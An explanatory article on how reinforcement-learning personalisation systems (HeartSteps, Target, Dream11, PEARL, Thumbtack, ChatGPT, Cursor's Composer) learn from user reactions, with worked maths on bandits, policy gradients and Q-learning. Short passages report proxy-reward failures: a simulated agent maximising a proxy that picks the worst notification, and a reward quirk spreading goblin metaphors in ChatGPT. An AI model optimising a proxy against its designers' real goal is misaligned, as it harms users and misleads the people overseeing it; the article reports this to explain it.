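# How reinforcement-learning personalisation systems adapt to users, and why their behaviour is hard to predict

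## What is a reinforcement-learning personalisation system, and what would it mean to predict one?

A reinforcement-learning personalisation system is a program that learns by trial and error what to show, send or say to each user. It makes a choice, measures the user's reaction, and then favours choices that have drawn better reactions. Shops use such programs to arrange their web pages, health apps to time messages, and a fantasy-sports company has used one to set which contests its customers could enter. Researchers developed reinforcement learning mostly on games and machine control, where a program can often practise in a simulator for as long as it needs. Nobody has an equally good simulator of a person, and real users may leave if the system practises on them for too long.

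### The loop in a walking app

HeartSteps, a research app that encourages walking, shows the whole process on a small scale. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the app's second version, designed for a 90-day trial with people who had mildly raised blood pressure. Five times a day, about two and a half hours apart, the app decides whether to suggest a walk.

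At each of those moments, it collects data on the user's location, steps in the last half hour, yesterday's step total, the temperature, how much the user's walking at this time of day has varied over the past week, and how many messages have been sent recently. If the sensors suggest that the user is driving, it sends nothing. Otherwise it calculates a probability of sending a message and decides at random using that probability. Half an hour later it counts the user's steps. Every night it uses the day's results to update its estimate of how much a message adds to the step count in different circumstances, which determines the next day's probabilities.

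*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sets out the standard terms, which apply directly to the app. The agent is the learning program. Its actions are sending the message and not sending it. The context, or state, is the information the agent has about the user and the moment when it chooses. The reward is the number it computes from the user's reaction, here the logarithm of the step count over the next 30 minutes, and the designers built the agent to increase it. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each context. Exploitation means choosing the action that currently looks best, and exploration means trying a different one to learn about it.

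The policy changes as the agent learns. It might start by giving a 0.3 chance of a message to a user who is at home after dinner, and if messages at that hour keep preceding walks, the chance might be 0.6 a few weeks later. The HeartSteps team kept the probability between 0.1 and 0.8 so that the agent would go on testing both actions, however strongly the evidence favoured one. Agents differ in how they divide their choices between exploring and exploiting. The reward is a step count over half an hour, which is only a proxy for the months of activity the researchers cared about.

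### Bandits and full reinforcement learning

An agent can treat each decision as a gamble complete in itself. Such an agent is a bandit, a name borrowed from the slot machine, and if it takes the context into account it is a contextual bandit. It looks for the action *a* with the highest expected immediate reward in context *s*, written E[R | s, a]. Full reinforcement learning also counts how an action now changes later contexts and rewards. Its target is the expected value of a whole stream,

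R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to 1, sets how much the later rewards count. With γ at 0 only the first term survives and the problem is a bandit problem again. With γ at 0.9 the agent in effect looks about ten decisions ahead, since the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ).

Suppose a reminder brings 100 extra steps now but irritates the user enough that they take 30 fewer steps at each of the next five decision times. A bandit counts only the immediate gain of 100 steps, so it sends the reminder. An agent with γ = 0.9 also subtracts the later loss, about 111 discounted steps. The total is negative, so it does not send the reminder.

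The numbers are invented, but the worry has a basis in data from the first HeartSteps trial, where suggestions had less effect the longer people had been in the study. Liao and colleagues warned that an agent maximising only the immediate reward might send too many. Their agent is a compromise that also accounts for later effects, using a running tally of recent messages. At each decision time, it multiplies the old tally by 0.95 and adds 1 if a message has gone out since the previous decision time. A message keeps 77% of its weight after a day and 17% after a week. The agent uses the tally to estimate how much one more message would reduce future steps, and the likely gain from sending it has to exceed that reduction.

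*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes ADAPT, a nine-month trial scheduled to begin in fall 2026. The agent decides twice a day, Monday to Saturday, whether to send an activity suggestion, but its reward is a weekly score of how the participant feels about being active, so twelve decisions share one reward. The trial's causal diagram includes two routes from a suggestion to that score. The benefit route runs through the person moving more and looking forward to moving, which raises the score at the end of that week. In the burden route, the person gets fed up and finds the app less useful, which lowers the following week's score. A bandit rewarded only for the steps taken after each message would learn from the benefit but not from this delayed burden.

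Even so, Liu and colleagues report that most deployed systems in digital health are contextual bandits, though some of them allow for longer-term effects. Estimates of distant consequences vary more, so an agent that uses them can learn so slowly from limited data that one that looks less far ahead does better in practice.

### Two neighbours that are something else

Many feeds rank items by predicting clicks from past data. X, formerly Twitter, describes a roughly similar method for its For You feed, in which a model predicts the probability of each kind of engagement with a post, and the post's score is a weighted combination of those probabilities. A ranker of this kind can adapt, because its owners can retrain it on fresh clicks, but by itself it does not deliberately experiment. If no user has ever seen a certain item at the top of the page, the logs contain no data on how it would perform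 there, and a ranker that only predicts will not place it there to collect that data.

Click predictors and reinforcement-learning systems overlap, since a click predictor often sits inside a bandit. If a system adds a rule that sometimes picks an action in order to learn about it, and uses the results to update the predictor, the predictor becomes the exploiting part of a reinforcement-learning agent.

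An assistant can also adapt to its user without reinforcement learning, by storing notes. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* explains that ChatGPT can keep details a user has asked it to remember, such as dietary preferences, and can also draw on past chats. A user who mentions being vegetarian gets different restaurant advice the next day. The notes change the context but not the policy, because no reward has made any kind of reply more or less likely. Training the underlying model on users' ratings would be reinforcement learning, but that is a separate process.

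### Where such systems run

For example, *Designing for the Next Click* (Rath, Stiegler and colleagues, 2026) describes a contextual bandit at the American retailer Target that arranges recommendation carousels on product pages. It chooses and orders seven of eighteen carousels, and receives a reward of 1 when a user clicks on one. In a live test of almost two weeks, click-through was 4.9% higher on the website and 2.4% higher in the app than with a fixed, hand-written order.

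Dream11, an Indian fantasy-sports platform, let its agent change the product itself. *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (Agrawal, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent could enlarge, shrink or leave alone the contests in each of four groups, which makes 3⁴ = 81 possible actions. The reward combined revenue, which had the largest weight, with measures of engagement and retention. After a test on 6 million users in February and March 2025, the company extended the system to its whole user base in May and measured a revenue gain of about 0.5%, with no significant change in the number of daily active users.

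The largest health example is PEARL, a 2024 trial inside the Fitbit app. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, November 2026) reports the results. The trial enrolled 13,463 people. In the group with the learning agent, a contextual bandit chose one message a day from six themes and two delivery times. After a month, this group had raised its daily steps by 296 more than a group that got no messages. In the second month the lead was 210 steps, and the difference from a group that got messages at random was no longer statistically significant. These effects are modest and fairly typical of the gains reported in the live tests.

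### Two meanings of "adapting to users"

Such a system can learn a separate policy for each person, from that person's reactions alone. Or it can learn one policy from everyone's reactions, with facts about each person in the context, so that the same policy gives different people different actions. *Reinforcement learning for personalization* (den Hengst, Grua and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the choice with a video service. If each user has a separate agent, every agent has to learn from scratch that people like breakfast news in the morning. An agent shared by all users learns this once, and can also learn that people who enjoyed the first film of a series tend to enjoy the second.

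Pooling is the more common design. In their review of 166 studies, den Hengst and colleagues counted 91 with a single learner for all users, 59 with one per person and 11 with one per group of similar people. Their count stops in June 2018, but the three deployments above also pool data across users.

Pooling data across users helps because a single user provides too little to learn from. A PEARL participant received at most 60 messages of twelve kinds, or five of each kind if the agent divided them evenly. Day-to-day variation in walking easily hides any effect that five tries could show. Together, the 3,403 people in the learning group could provide reactions to about 204,000 messages. But pooling also pulls the policy towards what suits the average user, so someone who differs from the average in a way the context does not record will get the wrong treatment. Dream11's system tried to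 combine the two approaches by using a small user group's own results where they were statistically clear and a larger group's results where they were not.

Even the per-person designs use data from other people. Each HeartSteps user had a separate learner, but its starting estimates came from 37 people in the earlier trial. ADAPT likewise starts each participant's agent from previous data.

Users can't easily tell the two kinds of adaptation apart. If someone in PEARL began to get different messages in the third week, their habits might have changed, which altered the context, or the weekly retraining on everybody's data might have altered the policy. The features that most influenced the agent's choices were fixed (walking habits before the study, weight and age), so much of what looked personal was probably the agent treating people as members of a type.

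### Three senses of "hard to predict"

Calling these systems unpredictable can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

In the narrowest sense, predicting a system means predicting its next action. An observer with HeartSteps' full log and current policy could compute the exact chance that a user will get a message at a given moment. But the system is designed to keep that chance between 0.1 and 0.8, so even the best possible guess will be wrong at least one time in ten. Target's bandit, by contrast, scores each carousel and shows the top seven in order. Someone with the data and the context, neither of which the shopper has, could predict the next page with certainty.

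A wider question is which policy the agent will have learned after some weeks or months. This is hard to predict mainly because the designers do not know how people will react; if they did, they could write the policy themselves without the learning. PEARL shows how poor this advance knowledge can be. Behavioural scientists wrote a fixed rule that chose messages based on each person's answers to a survey about obstacles to exercise, and the group that received these messages did no better than the group that received random ones. The learning agent first favoured messages about planning and the benefits of exercise, then after about a week moved towards messages about the user's ability to be active. The question also covers whether a second run on new users would produce the same policy, since the agent would be learning from a different sample of people.

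The third sense of prediction is describing, in words rather than probabilities, what kind of strategy the system will learn, such as messaging people only when they are already restless or promoting whatever is on sale. How hard this is depends largely on the list of actions available to the system. A HeartSteps policy can only be a pattern of when to send a message and when not to. Dream11's agent had 81 actions, all concerning contest sizes. Target's had about 160 million possible orderings, but every one was an arrangement of the same eighteen carousels. An agent that writes its own sentences has no such list, so its designers have a much harder time saying beforehand what strategy it might learn.

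A system can be predictable in one of these senses and not in another. In the PEARL group with random messages, each of the twelve kinds had the same chance every day, so nobody could predict the next day's message, even though the whole team knew the full policy and knew it would never change. At Target, the team could compute the next page but had to run the test to learn that "Users also viewed" would rise and "Best selling new arrivals" would sink. When Liao and colleagues warned that a plain bandit might send too many reminders, they were predicting a kind of strategy from the reward alone. They could not say which users would get the extra reminders or at what hour.

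## How does a user's reaction change what the system does next?

The agent stores each reward with the context and action that preceded it. This new record, combined with earlier ones, changes how likely the agent is to choose each action in similar contexts. The records show how the user reacted to the action the agent took, but they never show how that user would have reacted to a different action at that moment.

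Suppose an app can send one of two messages, A or B, and receives a reward of 1 if the user taps the message and 0 otherwise. Users tap A 40% of the time and B 30% of the time, but nobody knows this yet. An agent that tries each message once, then always sends the one with the better average, can get stuck on the worse message. With probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, the user ignores the first A and taps the first B. A's average is then 0, while B's average will always stay above 0 because it includes one tap. The agent therefore keeps sending B and never gets the further reactions to A that could correct its mistake.

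At Target, Rath and colleagues said this gap was why they tested the carousel bandit on live customers instead of comparing algorithms on old logs.

Exploration gives the system data it lacks. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) describes the "cold-start problem", in which a new bandit has to try uncertain actions while it has little data, and this can make its early results worse. Exploration in a health app can also make users lose patience, as Gazi and colleagues point out for HeartSteps.

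### Rules for exploring

Suppose the app has now sent each message ten times, and users have tapped A four times and B three times. Designers have several standard rules for deciding what to send next.

The simplest is epsilon-greedy, defined in MIT's course notes *Reinforcement Learning*. With probability 1 − ε, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated reward. With probability ε, it picks one of all the actions at random, each equally likely. If ε is 0.1, the chance of sending A is 0.9 + 0.05 = 95%. It would also be 95% if users had tapped A nine times and B not at all, because the size of the gap between the two averages doesn't affect the probabilities.

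Softmax, also called Boltzmann exploration, does take account of it. The probability of action *a* is

P(a) = exp(η r̂ₐ) / Σ_b exp(η r̂_b)

where r̂ₐ is the estimated reward of *a*, the sum runs over all the actions, and η is a number that the designer chooses. With estimates of 0.4 and 0.3, an η of 1 gives A a 52% chance, an η of 10 gives it 73%, and an η of 50 gives it 99%. How much the agent explores therefore depends heavily on η, and the tap counts themselves do not show which value is right.

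An upper confidence bound rule rolls no dice. It gives each action a score, made of the estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty, and takes the action with the highest score. Target's bandit uses a version of this rule called LinUCB. Without any context, its formula for a message that the app has sent *n* times reduces to

score = taps / (n + 1) + α / √(n + 1)

where α sets the size of the bonus. With α at 1, A scores 0.67 and B scores 0.57, so the agent sends A. If the user ignores it, A's average and its bonus both shrink. After three ignored messages in a row, A's score is 0.553, below B's 0.574, and the agent switches to B. At that point the first term is still higher for A (0.286 against 0.273), but the agent has sent B fewer times, so B's bonus is larger.

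Thompson sampling, which William R. Thompson proposed in 1933, chooses each action with the probability, given the data so far, that it is the best one. To calculate that probability the agent needs a starting assumption, or prior. With a uniform prior, every tap rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible before the first message goes out. After four taps in ten, the plausibility of a rate *p* for message A is proportional to p⁴(1 − p)⁶, a curve known as the Beta(5, 7) distribution, with its mean at 5/12. For B the curve is Beta(4, 8), with its mean at 4/12. The curves overlap a good deal, because ten tries say little about a tap rate. Integrating over all pairs of rates in which A's is the higher gives

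P(A's rate > B's rate) ≈ 0.67

so the agent sends A about two times in three. It can skip the integral by drawing one random rate from each curve and sending the message with the higher draw. If it sends A and the user taps, the chance of A next time rises to 75%. If the user ignores it, the chance drops to 61%.

The rules differ most in how they respond to more evidence. Suppose the tap rates stay at 40% and 30%, but the app has now tried each message 100 times. Epsilon-greedy and softmax still send A as often as before, because the two averages have not changed. Thompson sampling raises the chance of A from 67% to about 93%, because a ten-point gap is much less likely to be luck after 100 tries. The upper confidence bound rule shrinks its bonuses to about a third of their size, so a smaller difference between the averages is enough for the agent to settle on one message.

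It is less clear how much the choice of exploration rule matters in practice. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) compares Thompson sampling with an even split in a simulation based on the open rates of real marketing messages. The two methods were about equally good at finding the best message, but Thompson sampling lost less reward during the search. Over 100,000 sends, with 30 AI-refined messages and ten human-written ones to choose from, its regret (the reward lost by not sending the best message every time) was 66% lower than if the best human-written message had always been sent. In this simulation, the exploration rule affected what people received during the test more than it affected which message won.

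### Exploration that nobody planned

An agent can also explore without any such rule. In *RIE-Greedy*, Li, de Queiroz Casanova and colleagues (2025) traced one source of this exploration to the way engineers ordinarily fit prediction models. Many commercial systems estimate rewards with boosted trees, a model that starts from one overall average and adds small corrections one at a time. To stop the model from fitting noise, engineers usually set aside a random part of the data and stop adding corrections once they no longer improve predictions on that part.

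The team sets aside some of the records at random, so two fits of the model to the same records can stop at different points and rank the actions differently. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate will then sometimes change its choice, even though nobody programmed it to explore.

With two messages, the model starts by predicting the same tap rate for both, and its first correction separates them. The fitting procedure keeps this correction only if the two halves of the data agree on which message is better. Otherwise, the messages stay tied and the agent picks one at random. Li and colleagues proved that, with enough data, the probability of a tie equals the two-sided p-value of a test for a difference between the messages, which is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if users liked both equally. The agent sends the message with the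 lower average in half of the ties, so that message's chance of being sent is half the p-value. If message A gets four taps in ten sends and message B gets three in ten, B's chance is about 32%, compared with 33% under Thompson sampling.

The proof covers only two messages and no context. For a more realistic case, the researchers simulated an email campaign with 50 possible offers, based on about 200,000 real decisions. When customers' preferences stayed fixed, the methods did about equally well. When preferences drifted partway through, the agent with no exploration rule adapted fastest, and adding a rule helped little or not at all. The size of the effect in a live campaign is uncertain, but a team that believes it has switched exploration off may still be experimenting on its users.

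### Changing the probabilities directly

All the methods above estimate how good each action is and then turn the estimates into a choice. A policy gradient changes the policy itself. In its simplest form, the agent stores a preference Hₐ for each action and converts the preferences into probabilities with the softmax formula:

π(a) = exp(Hₐ) / Σ_b exp(H_b)

Only the differences between preferences affect the probabilities, so adding 1,000 to every preference leaves every probability the same (McGill University, *Gradient-Bandit Algorithms*, lecture slides, 2023).

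The aim is to change the preferences so that the expected reward goes up. Let q(b) be the true average reward of action *b*. The expected reward of the whole policy is

J = Σ_b π(b) q(b)

Raising Hₐ a little raises the probability of *a* and lowers all the others. The exact rate of change is ∂π(b)/∂Hₐ = π(b)(1[b = a] − π(a)), where 1[b = a] equals 1 if *b* and *a* are the same action and 0 otherwise. Putting this into the formula for J gives

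∂J/∂Hₐ = Σ_b π(b) q(b) (1[b = a] − π(a)) = π(a)(q(a) − J)

The preference for an action should rise if its average reward is above the policy's average, and fall if it is below. The expression for this change is closely related to the replicator equation of evolutionary theory.

The agent does not know q. But the sum in the middle weights each action by π(b), which is how often the agent takes it. The agent can therefore take one action, observe one reward R, and use R(1[a = action taken] − π(a)) as an estimate of the slope. A single estimate is rough, but the estimates are right on average. The update that Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, use is

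Hₐ ← Hₐ + α (R − R̄)(1[a = action taken] − π(a))

where α is now the step size and R̄ is a baseline, usually the average of past rewards. Because the probabilities always add up to 1, the baseline cancels out of the average and does not change the direction of learning. Its purpose is to make single steps less erratic.

Suppose A and B both start with a preference of 0, so each has a 50% chance of being sent. The step size is 1, the baseline is 0, and a tap gives a reward of 1. The agent sends A and the user taps it. A's preference rises by 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, and B's falls by 0.5. The gap between them is now 1, so the probability of sending A rises from 50% to 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Real systems use much smaller steps, since a single tap is weak evidence.

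A second tap on A would raise its probability only from 73% to 82%, because the factor (1 − π(a)) shrinks as an action becomes more probable. If the agent sent B instead and the user tapped it, A would fall from 73% to 39%. Rewards for rare actions cause large changes in the probabilities, but the agent has few chances to receive them because it seldom takes those actions.

The effect of a user's reaction depends on the baseline the designer chooses. If the baseline is 0, an ignored message changes nothing, because its reward is also 0. But if the baseline is 0.35, the average tap rate in the example, an ignored message counts as worse than usual. Starting again from 50%, one ignored A would then lower A's chance to 41%, and one tap would raise it to 66%, compared with 73% when the baseline is 0.

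As *Gradient Bandits* (2019) explains, the same method works for any policy whose probabilities have a slope the programmer can calculate, from a short list of preferences to a large neural network. The method needs only the action taken and the reward that followed.

### Counting later reactions

Full reinforcement learning also counts later rewards, weighted by the discount factor γ, which can make it worthwhile to accept a poor reaction now.

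Suppose message B asks the user to set a goal for the week. Users tap B with probability 0.3, compared with 0.4 for A, but they tap the next message with probability 0.6 after seeing B and 0.4 after seeing A. If each tap counts as 1 and the second is weighted by the discount factor γ, A is worth 0.4 + 0.4γ over two messages and B is worth 0.3 + 0.6γ. B is worth more if γ is above 0.5. With γ at 0.9, the totals are 0.76 for A and 0.84 for B, so the agent should send B even though users tap it less often.

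The agent has to learn these later values from experience too. A common method is Q-learning, which stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward that follows action *a* in context *s*. After each step it makes the correction

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the next context, and the maximum is over the actions *a′* available in that context. The bracket is the difference between the new evidence and the old estimate. Suppose the estimate for B is 0.5. The agent sends B and the user ignores it, so *r* is 0, but the user opens the app that evening, and in that context the best action has an estimated value of 0.6. With γ at 0.9, the new evidence is 0 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which is more than 0.5. The estimate for B therefore goes up, and the agent becomes more likely to send B again even though the user ignored it.

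Learning about distant rewards this way can be slow. The MIT notes give the example of a robot that can step left for a reward of 1 or walk down a ten-step hallway to the right for a reward of 1,000. After its first trip down the hallway, the robot updates only the value of the last step. After the second trip, it also updates the value of the step before that. The estimate at the starting point stays at zero until the tenth trip, when it rises to 387 if the discount factor γ is 0.9. Stepping left repeatedly is worth only 10, so the robot should take the hallway. If the designer sets γ to 0.5 instead and keeps the rewards the same, the hallway is worth 1.95 from the starting point and stepping left repeatedly is worth 2, so the robot should step left.

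Q-learning is guaranteed to find the true values only if the agent tries every action in every context infinitely often and reduces its step size on a suitable schedule. A HeartSteps user provides at most 450 decisions in 90 days, so one user's data cannot meet the first condition.

### HeartSteps as it ran

HeartSteps is a real system whose designers had to deal with so little data. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its second trial ran between January 2019 and February 2020 with 59 people. A third trial followed roughly the same protocol with 60 people from October 2019 to March 2021. *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes the algorithm as it ran for 91 users and reanalyses their data to see how much of the apparent personalisation could be due to chance.

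Each user first wore a tracker for a week without receiving any suggestions. In the second week, the app sent a suggestion with a fixed probability of 0.25 at each of the five daily decision times, and the agent learned from the results. From the third week, the agent set the probabilities itself.

Its model of the reward, the logarithm of the steps taken in the next 30 minutes, has two parts plus random noise:

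R = g(s)·α + A × f(s)·β + noise

The first part predicts how much the user would walk without a suggestion, based on facts such as the temperature and the steps taken in the previous half hour. The second part is the extra effect of a suggestion, where A is 1 if the app sent one and 0 if not. This effect depends on a constant and four facts: the tally of recent messages, how much the user used the app the day before, whether they are away from home and work, and whether their walking at that hour has been irregular lately. The vectors α and β hold the weights, and the agent's decisions depend on β.

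Separating the two parts keeps the system from crediting a suggestion with steps the user would have taken anyway. A user who was already walking will probably take many steps in the next half hour whether or not the phone buzzes. Liao and colleagues found in the first trial's data that earlier steps predicted later steps very well but did not significantly predict how much a suggestion added, so they used earlier steps only in the part that models ordinary walking. The nightly calculation also corrects for how likely the agent was to send each suggestion. This keeps the estimated effect unbiased even if the model of ordinary walking is wrong, as long as the model of the effect is right.

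The noise and the prior are both Gaussian (bell-shaped), so each night's update produces another Gaussian distribution for β. At a decision time, that distribution gives the suggestion's estimated effect a mean *m* and a standard deviation *v*. The agent then calculates

p = Φ((m − threshold) / v)

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. With a threshold of 0, *p* is the probability that a suggestion would help at all, and the rule is ordinary Thompson sampling between sending and staying silent. The threshold is the correction for over-messaging, the later reward that the agent expects to lose by sending. The agent recalculates it every night, using a simplified model of the future in which only the tally of recent messages changes.

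Looking ahead requires a discount factor. Liao and colleagues tried six values, from 0 to 0.95, on simulated users built from the first trial, and 0.9 gave the highest total reward in all three rounds of testing. On further simulated data, the full algorithm got more reward than an ordinary Thompson sampling bandit for 29 of 37 participants. Looking ahead may not account for all of that difference, because the ordinary bandit also lacked the correction for sending probabilities.

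The last step turns *p* into the probability of sending a suggestion. The version that Ghosh and colleagues describe raised the lower limit from 0.1 to 0.2 and used the formula

sending probability = min(0.8, 0.2 + 1.6 × max(p − 0.5, 0))

If *p*, the probability that sending a suggestion is the better choice, is 0.5 or less, the app sends one 20% of the time. Above 0.5, the chance of sending one rises steeply, reaching its upper limit of 80% when *p* is 0.875. When *p* is two-thirds, for example, the app sends a suggestion 47% of the time, whereas unmodified Thompson sampling would send one two-thirds of the time.

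The prior put the constant part of the effect at 0.47 with a variance of 4.93, a standard deviation of about 2.2. With the other four facts and the threshold set to zero, *p* is 0.58 and the sending probability is 33%. If several weeks of data on the user's reactions leave the estimate at 0.47 but cut its standard deviation to 0.5, *p* rises to 0.83 and the sending probability to 72%. The app then sends more than twice as many suggestions because the estimate is more certain, even though its value hasn't changed.

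The limits keep the agent exploring and let researchers analyse the data afterwards. They also ensure that a user who never responds still gets an average of one suggestion a day if all five decision times are available. For one such user in the pilot, the estimated effect dropped below zero, but the design then in use kept sending suggestions with a probability of 0.2 to 0.4, which Liao and colleagues judged too high. Under the later formula, the probability would have stayed at 0.2.

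Another pilot user responded strongly to suggestions at first but became less responsive from around 10 July, probably because there had been so many. The probability of sending a suggestion did not start to fall until about 16 July, six days and 30 decision times later. Liao and colleagues said that the correction for over-messaging should have reacted faster. Across the eight pilot users, the average step count after a decision time was 125 higher than in the first week, and seven of the eight improved. The pilot had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the improvement was due to the suggestions.

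Liu and colleagues take the starting estimates for the agent in their nine-month trial from an earlier trial in cardiac patients. In that trial, the app sent an activity suggestion with a fixed probability of 0.5 twice a day. Much of the exploring will therefore be over before the first participant enrols in the new trial.

### A shop's bandit in 2026

Target's carousel bandit handles a reaction quite differently. For each carousel *a*, it calculates

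score = x·θₐ + α √(xᵀ Aₐ⁻¹ x)

where *x* is a list of 24 numbers describing the context, θₐ holds the learned weights, and Aₐ is a matrix that grows each time the page shows the carousel. The first term is the predicted reward. The second is the uncertainty bonus, which is large when the page has rarely shown this carousel in similar contexts. Most of the 24 numbers describe the product, such as its category, its price and whether it is on sale. Only six concern the visitor, and they record whether that person has recently viewed, bought or added to the cart this product or others in its category.

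When a user clicks on a carousel below a sofa listing, the system logs a reward of 1. It retrains its model every day on data from recent days, so the next day that carousel scores slightly higher for everyone who looks at sofas, and the change is almost the same for the person who clicked as for everyone else.

A click can count for more or less depending on its position on the page. Visitors often do not scroll to the lower carousels, so Rath and colleagues describe an optional correction that divides the reward by how often people see that position relative to the top one. A click in a position seen a quarter as often as the top one counts as four, unless that exceeds a fixed maximum. They acknowledge that the correction becomes erratic for rarely seen positions.

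In the live test, the estimated daily regret rose at first and levelled off after three days. This estimate relied on another model's predictions of what the unseen carousels would have earned, so it is weaker evidence than the measured rise in clicks. LinUCB explores less as records accumulate, whereas HeartSteps keeps exploring because of its limits on the sending probability. Target's moving window probably keeps LinUCB from ceasing to explore entirely, because a neglected carousel's uncertainty bonus should grow again once its records drop out of the window. At Dream11, Agrawal and colleagues are considering similar ways to give old reactions less weight.

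### Reactions that arrive too late

Some of the reactions that companies care about take weeks, whereas a click takes seconds. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) describes a bandit at the online marketplace Thumbtack that chooses among five push notifications. The company wants people to take a valuable step such as making a booking, but it finds out too late to use that as the agent's reward, so the agent learns from a quicker reaction as a proxy.

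How often the proxy gives a usable signal affects how fast the agent learns. In simulations and on a public test dataset, some pairs of proxies looked equally good in a single calculation on past data, but the agent learned faster with the one that gave a usable signal more often.

A proxy can also lead the agent to choose the wrong message. The team simulated users for whom the proxy and the real outcome were strongly correlated from person to person (0.77), but the worst messages artificially inflated the proxy the most. As a result, ranking messages by the proxy exactly reversed their ranking by the real outcome. An agent that maximised this proxy chose the worst message, and the real outcome was 50% lower than if it had picked messages at random. The team recommends comparing the two rankings before launch and stopping if they clearly disagree. For Thumbtack's own notifications, the correlation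 between the rankings was −0.80, but with only five notifications the estimate was too uncertain to show whether the rankings were really opposed.

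## How do language-model assistants learn from the people who use them?

HeartSteps chose between two actions, and Target's bandit arranged eighteen carousels. A language-model assistant's action is the reply it writes, which it builds from tokens (words or pieces of words). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens. A simple bandit choosing between two messages can keep an average reward for each, but no agent can do this for so many replies.

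A policy gradient gets around this because it changes the policy directly. At each position the model gives every token a probability, using the softmax formula, and the program draws one at random. The probability of a whole reply *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of these probabilities:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

If a reply receives more reward than usual, training makes that reply slightly more likely by adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how probable each reply is.

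### Sampling as exploration

The random draw also lets the model explore. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model Composer on simulated programming tasks. The model attempts each task several times, with random draws making the attempts differ, and training favours the attempts that earn more reward than the others.

Training cannot reward a strategy that the model never samples. If the model samples eight replies to each of 10,000 prompts, a strategy with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per reply will appear about 80 times. One with a probability of 1 in a million has about an 8% chance of appearing at all, however much users would have liked it.

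Researchers disagree about how tightly this limits what a model can learn. Some argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, which would improve its average attempt but hardly change the best of several. For Composer 2, both improved during training, and Cursor's researchers concluded that the model was covering more correct solutions. That is evidence against simple narrowing, but the model may already have been able to find the new solutions on rare occasions. A solution that a model finds once in 1,000 attempts will appear in about 1% of batches of ten. If training raises its probability to 1 in 10, it will appear in about 65% of them.

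A language model uses the same weights for every reply, so a reward earned in one context can also change its behaviour in others. At Target, by contrast, each carousel has its own weights, so a click on one does not change the predicted reward of another. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about goblins and similar creatures while training ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, however, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in replies written with and without the Nerdy instructions. The company then reused some of the model's replies as training examples, which reinforced the habit. The reward came from OpenAI's own scoring, but the effects of a reward based on users' reactions could spread in the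 same way.

### Changing the context or changing the weights

An assistant can respond to feedback without any change in its weights. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether water is wet, requests a yes-or-no answer, gets a full sentence, and complains. The complaint is now part of the context, so the next reply is more likely to follow the instruction. In a new conversation, the model is as likely to make the mistake as it was before.

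Stored memory carries information from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process, introduced in April 2025, that reads past chats and writes notes without the user asking. The 2026 version also updates old notes, for example by changing a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore into one about a past trip.

Unlike a stored note, a change to the weights alters the model's policy, usually for everyone who uses the model. Ordinary conversation is also harder to turn into a weight change than into a note. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the usual deployed model as static, meaning that it does not learn from the tasks it is given. One obstacle is that users and their software mostly return text, such as a complaint or an error message, whereas standard reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward.

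*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes learning directly from real conversations, partly by using what users say next to rewrite unsatisfactory replies. The method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* calculates the probability of each token in the original reply twice, with and without a user's complaint in the context. Suppose the word "water" has a probability of 0.5 without the complaint and 0.05 with it. Its score is the natural logarithm of the ratio, −2.3, so training makes the word less likely. The word "yes" keeps about the same probability and gets a score near zero. Training therefore corrects the part of the reply that caused the complaint, which a single thumbs-down could not identify.

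The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"* describes a Princeton University system that applies this kind of learning to a personal agent while its owner is using it. In the simpler of its two methods, another model uses the owner's next message to classify the agent's action as good, bad or neutral. A repeated question, for instance, counts as a sign of dissatisfaction. The second method also uses the content of a correction, such as a remark that the agent should have checked a file first. Training then updates the weights in the background while the agent keeps answering.

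### How Composer learned from programmers

Cursor has done this commercially, with a shared model. It had already trained Tab, a model that suggests the next piece of code, on whether programmers accepted or rejected its suggestions. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) by RLinf, a team that builds training software. RLinf tried to reproduce the method but did not have enough users, so it used another language model to score the suggestions.

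Composer carries out longer tasks, such as finding a bug and editing several files to fix it. Cursor first trains it in simulated projects, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Cursor's users were already supplying real conversations to learn from. Other researchers accept an imperfect simulation because learning from real people can take many trial conversations, each of which needs someone's time. For example, *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) uses simulated users to train an assistant to interact better.

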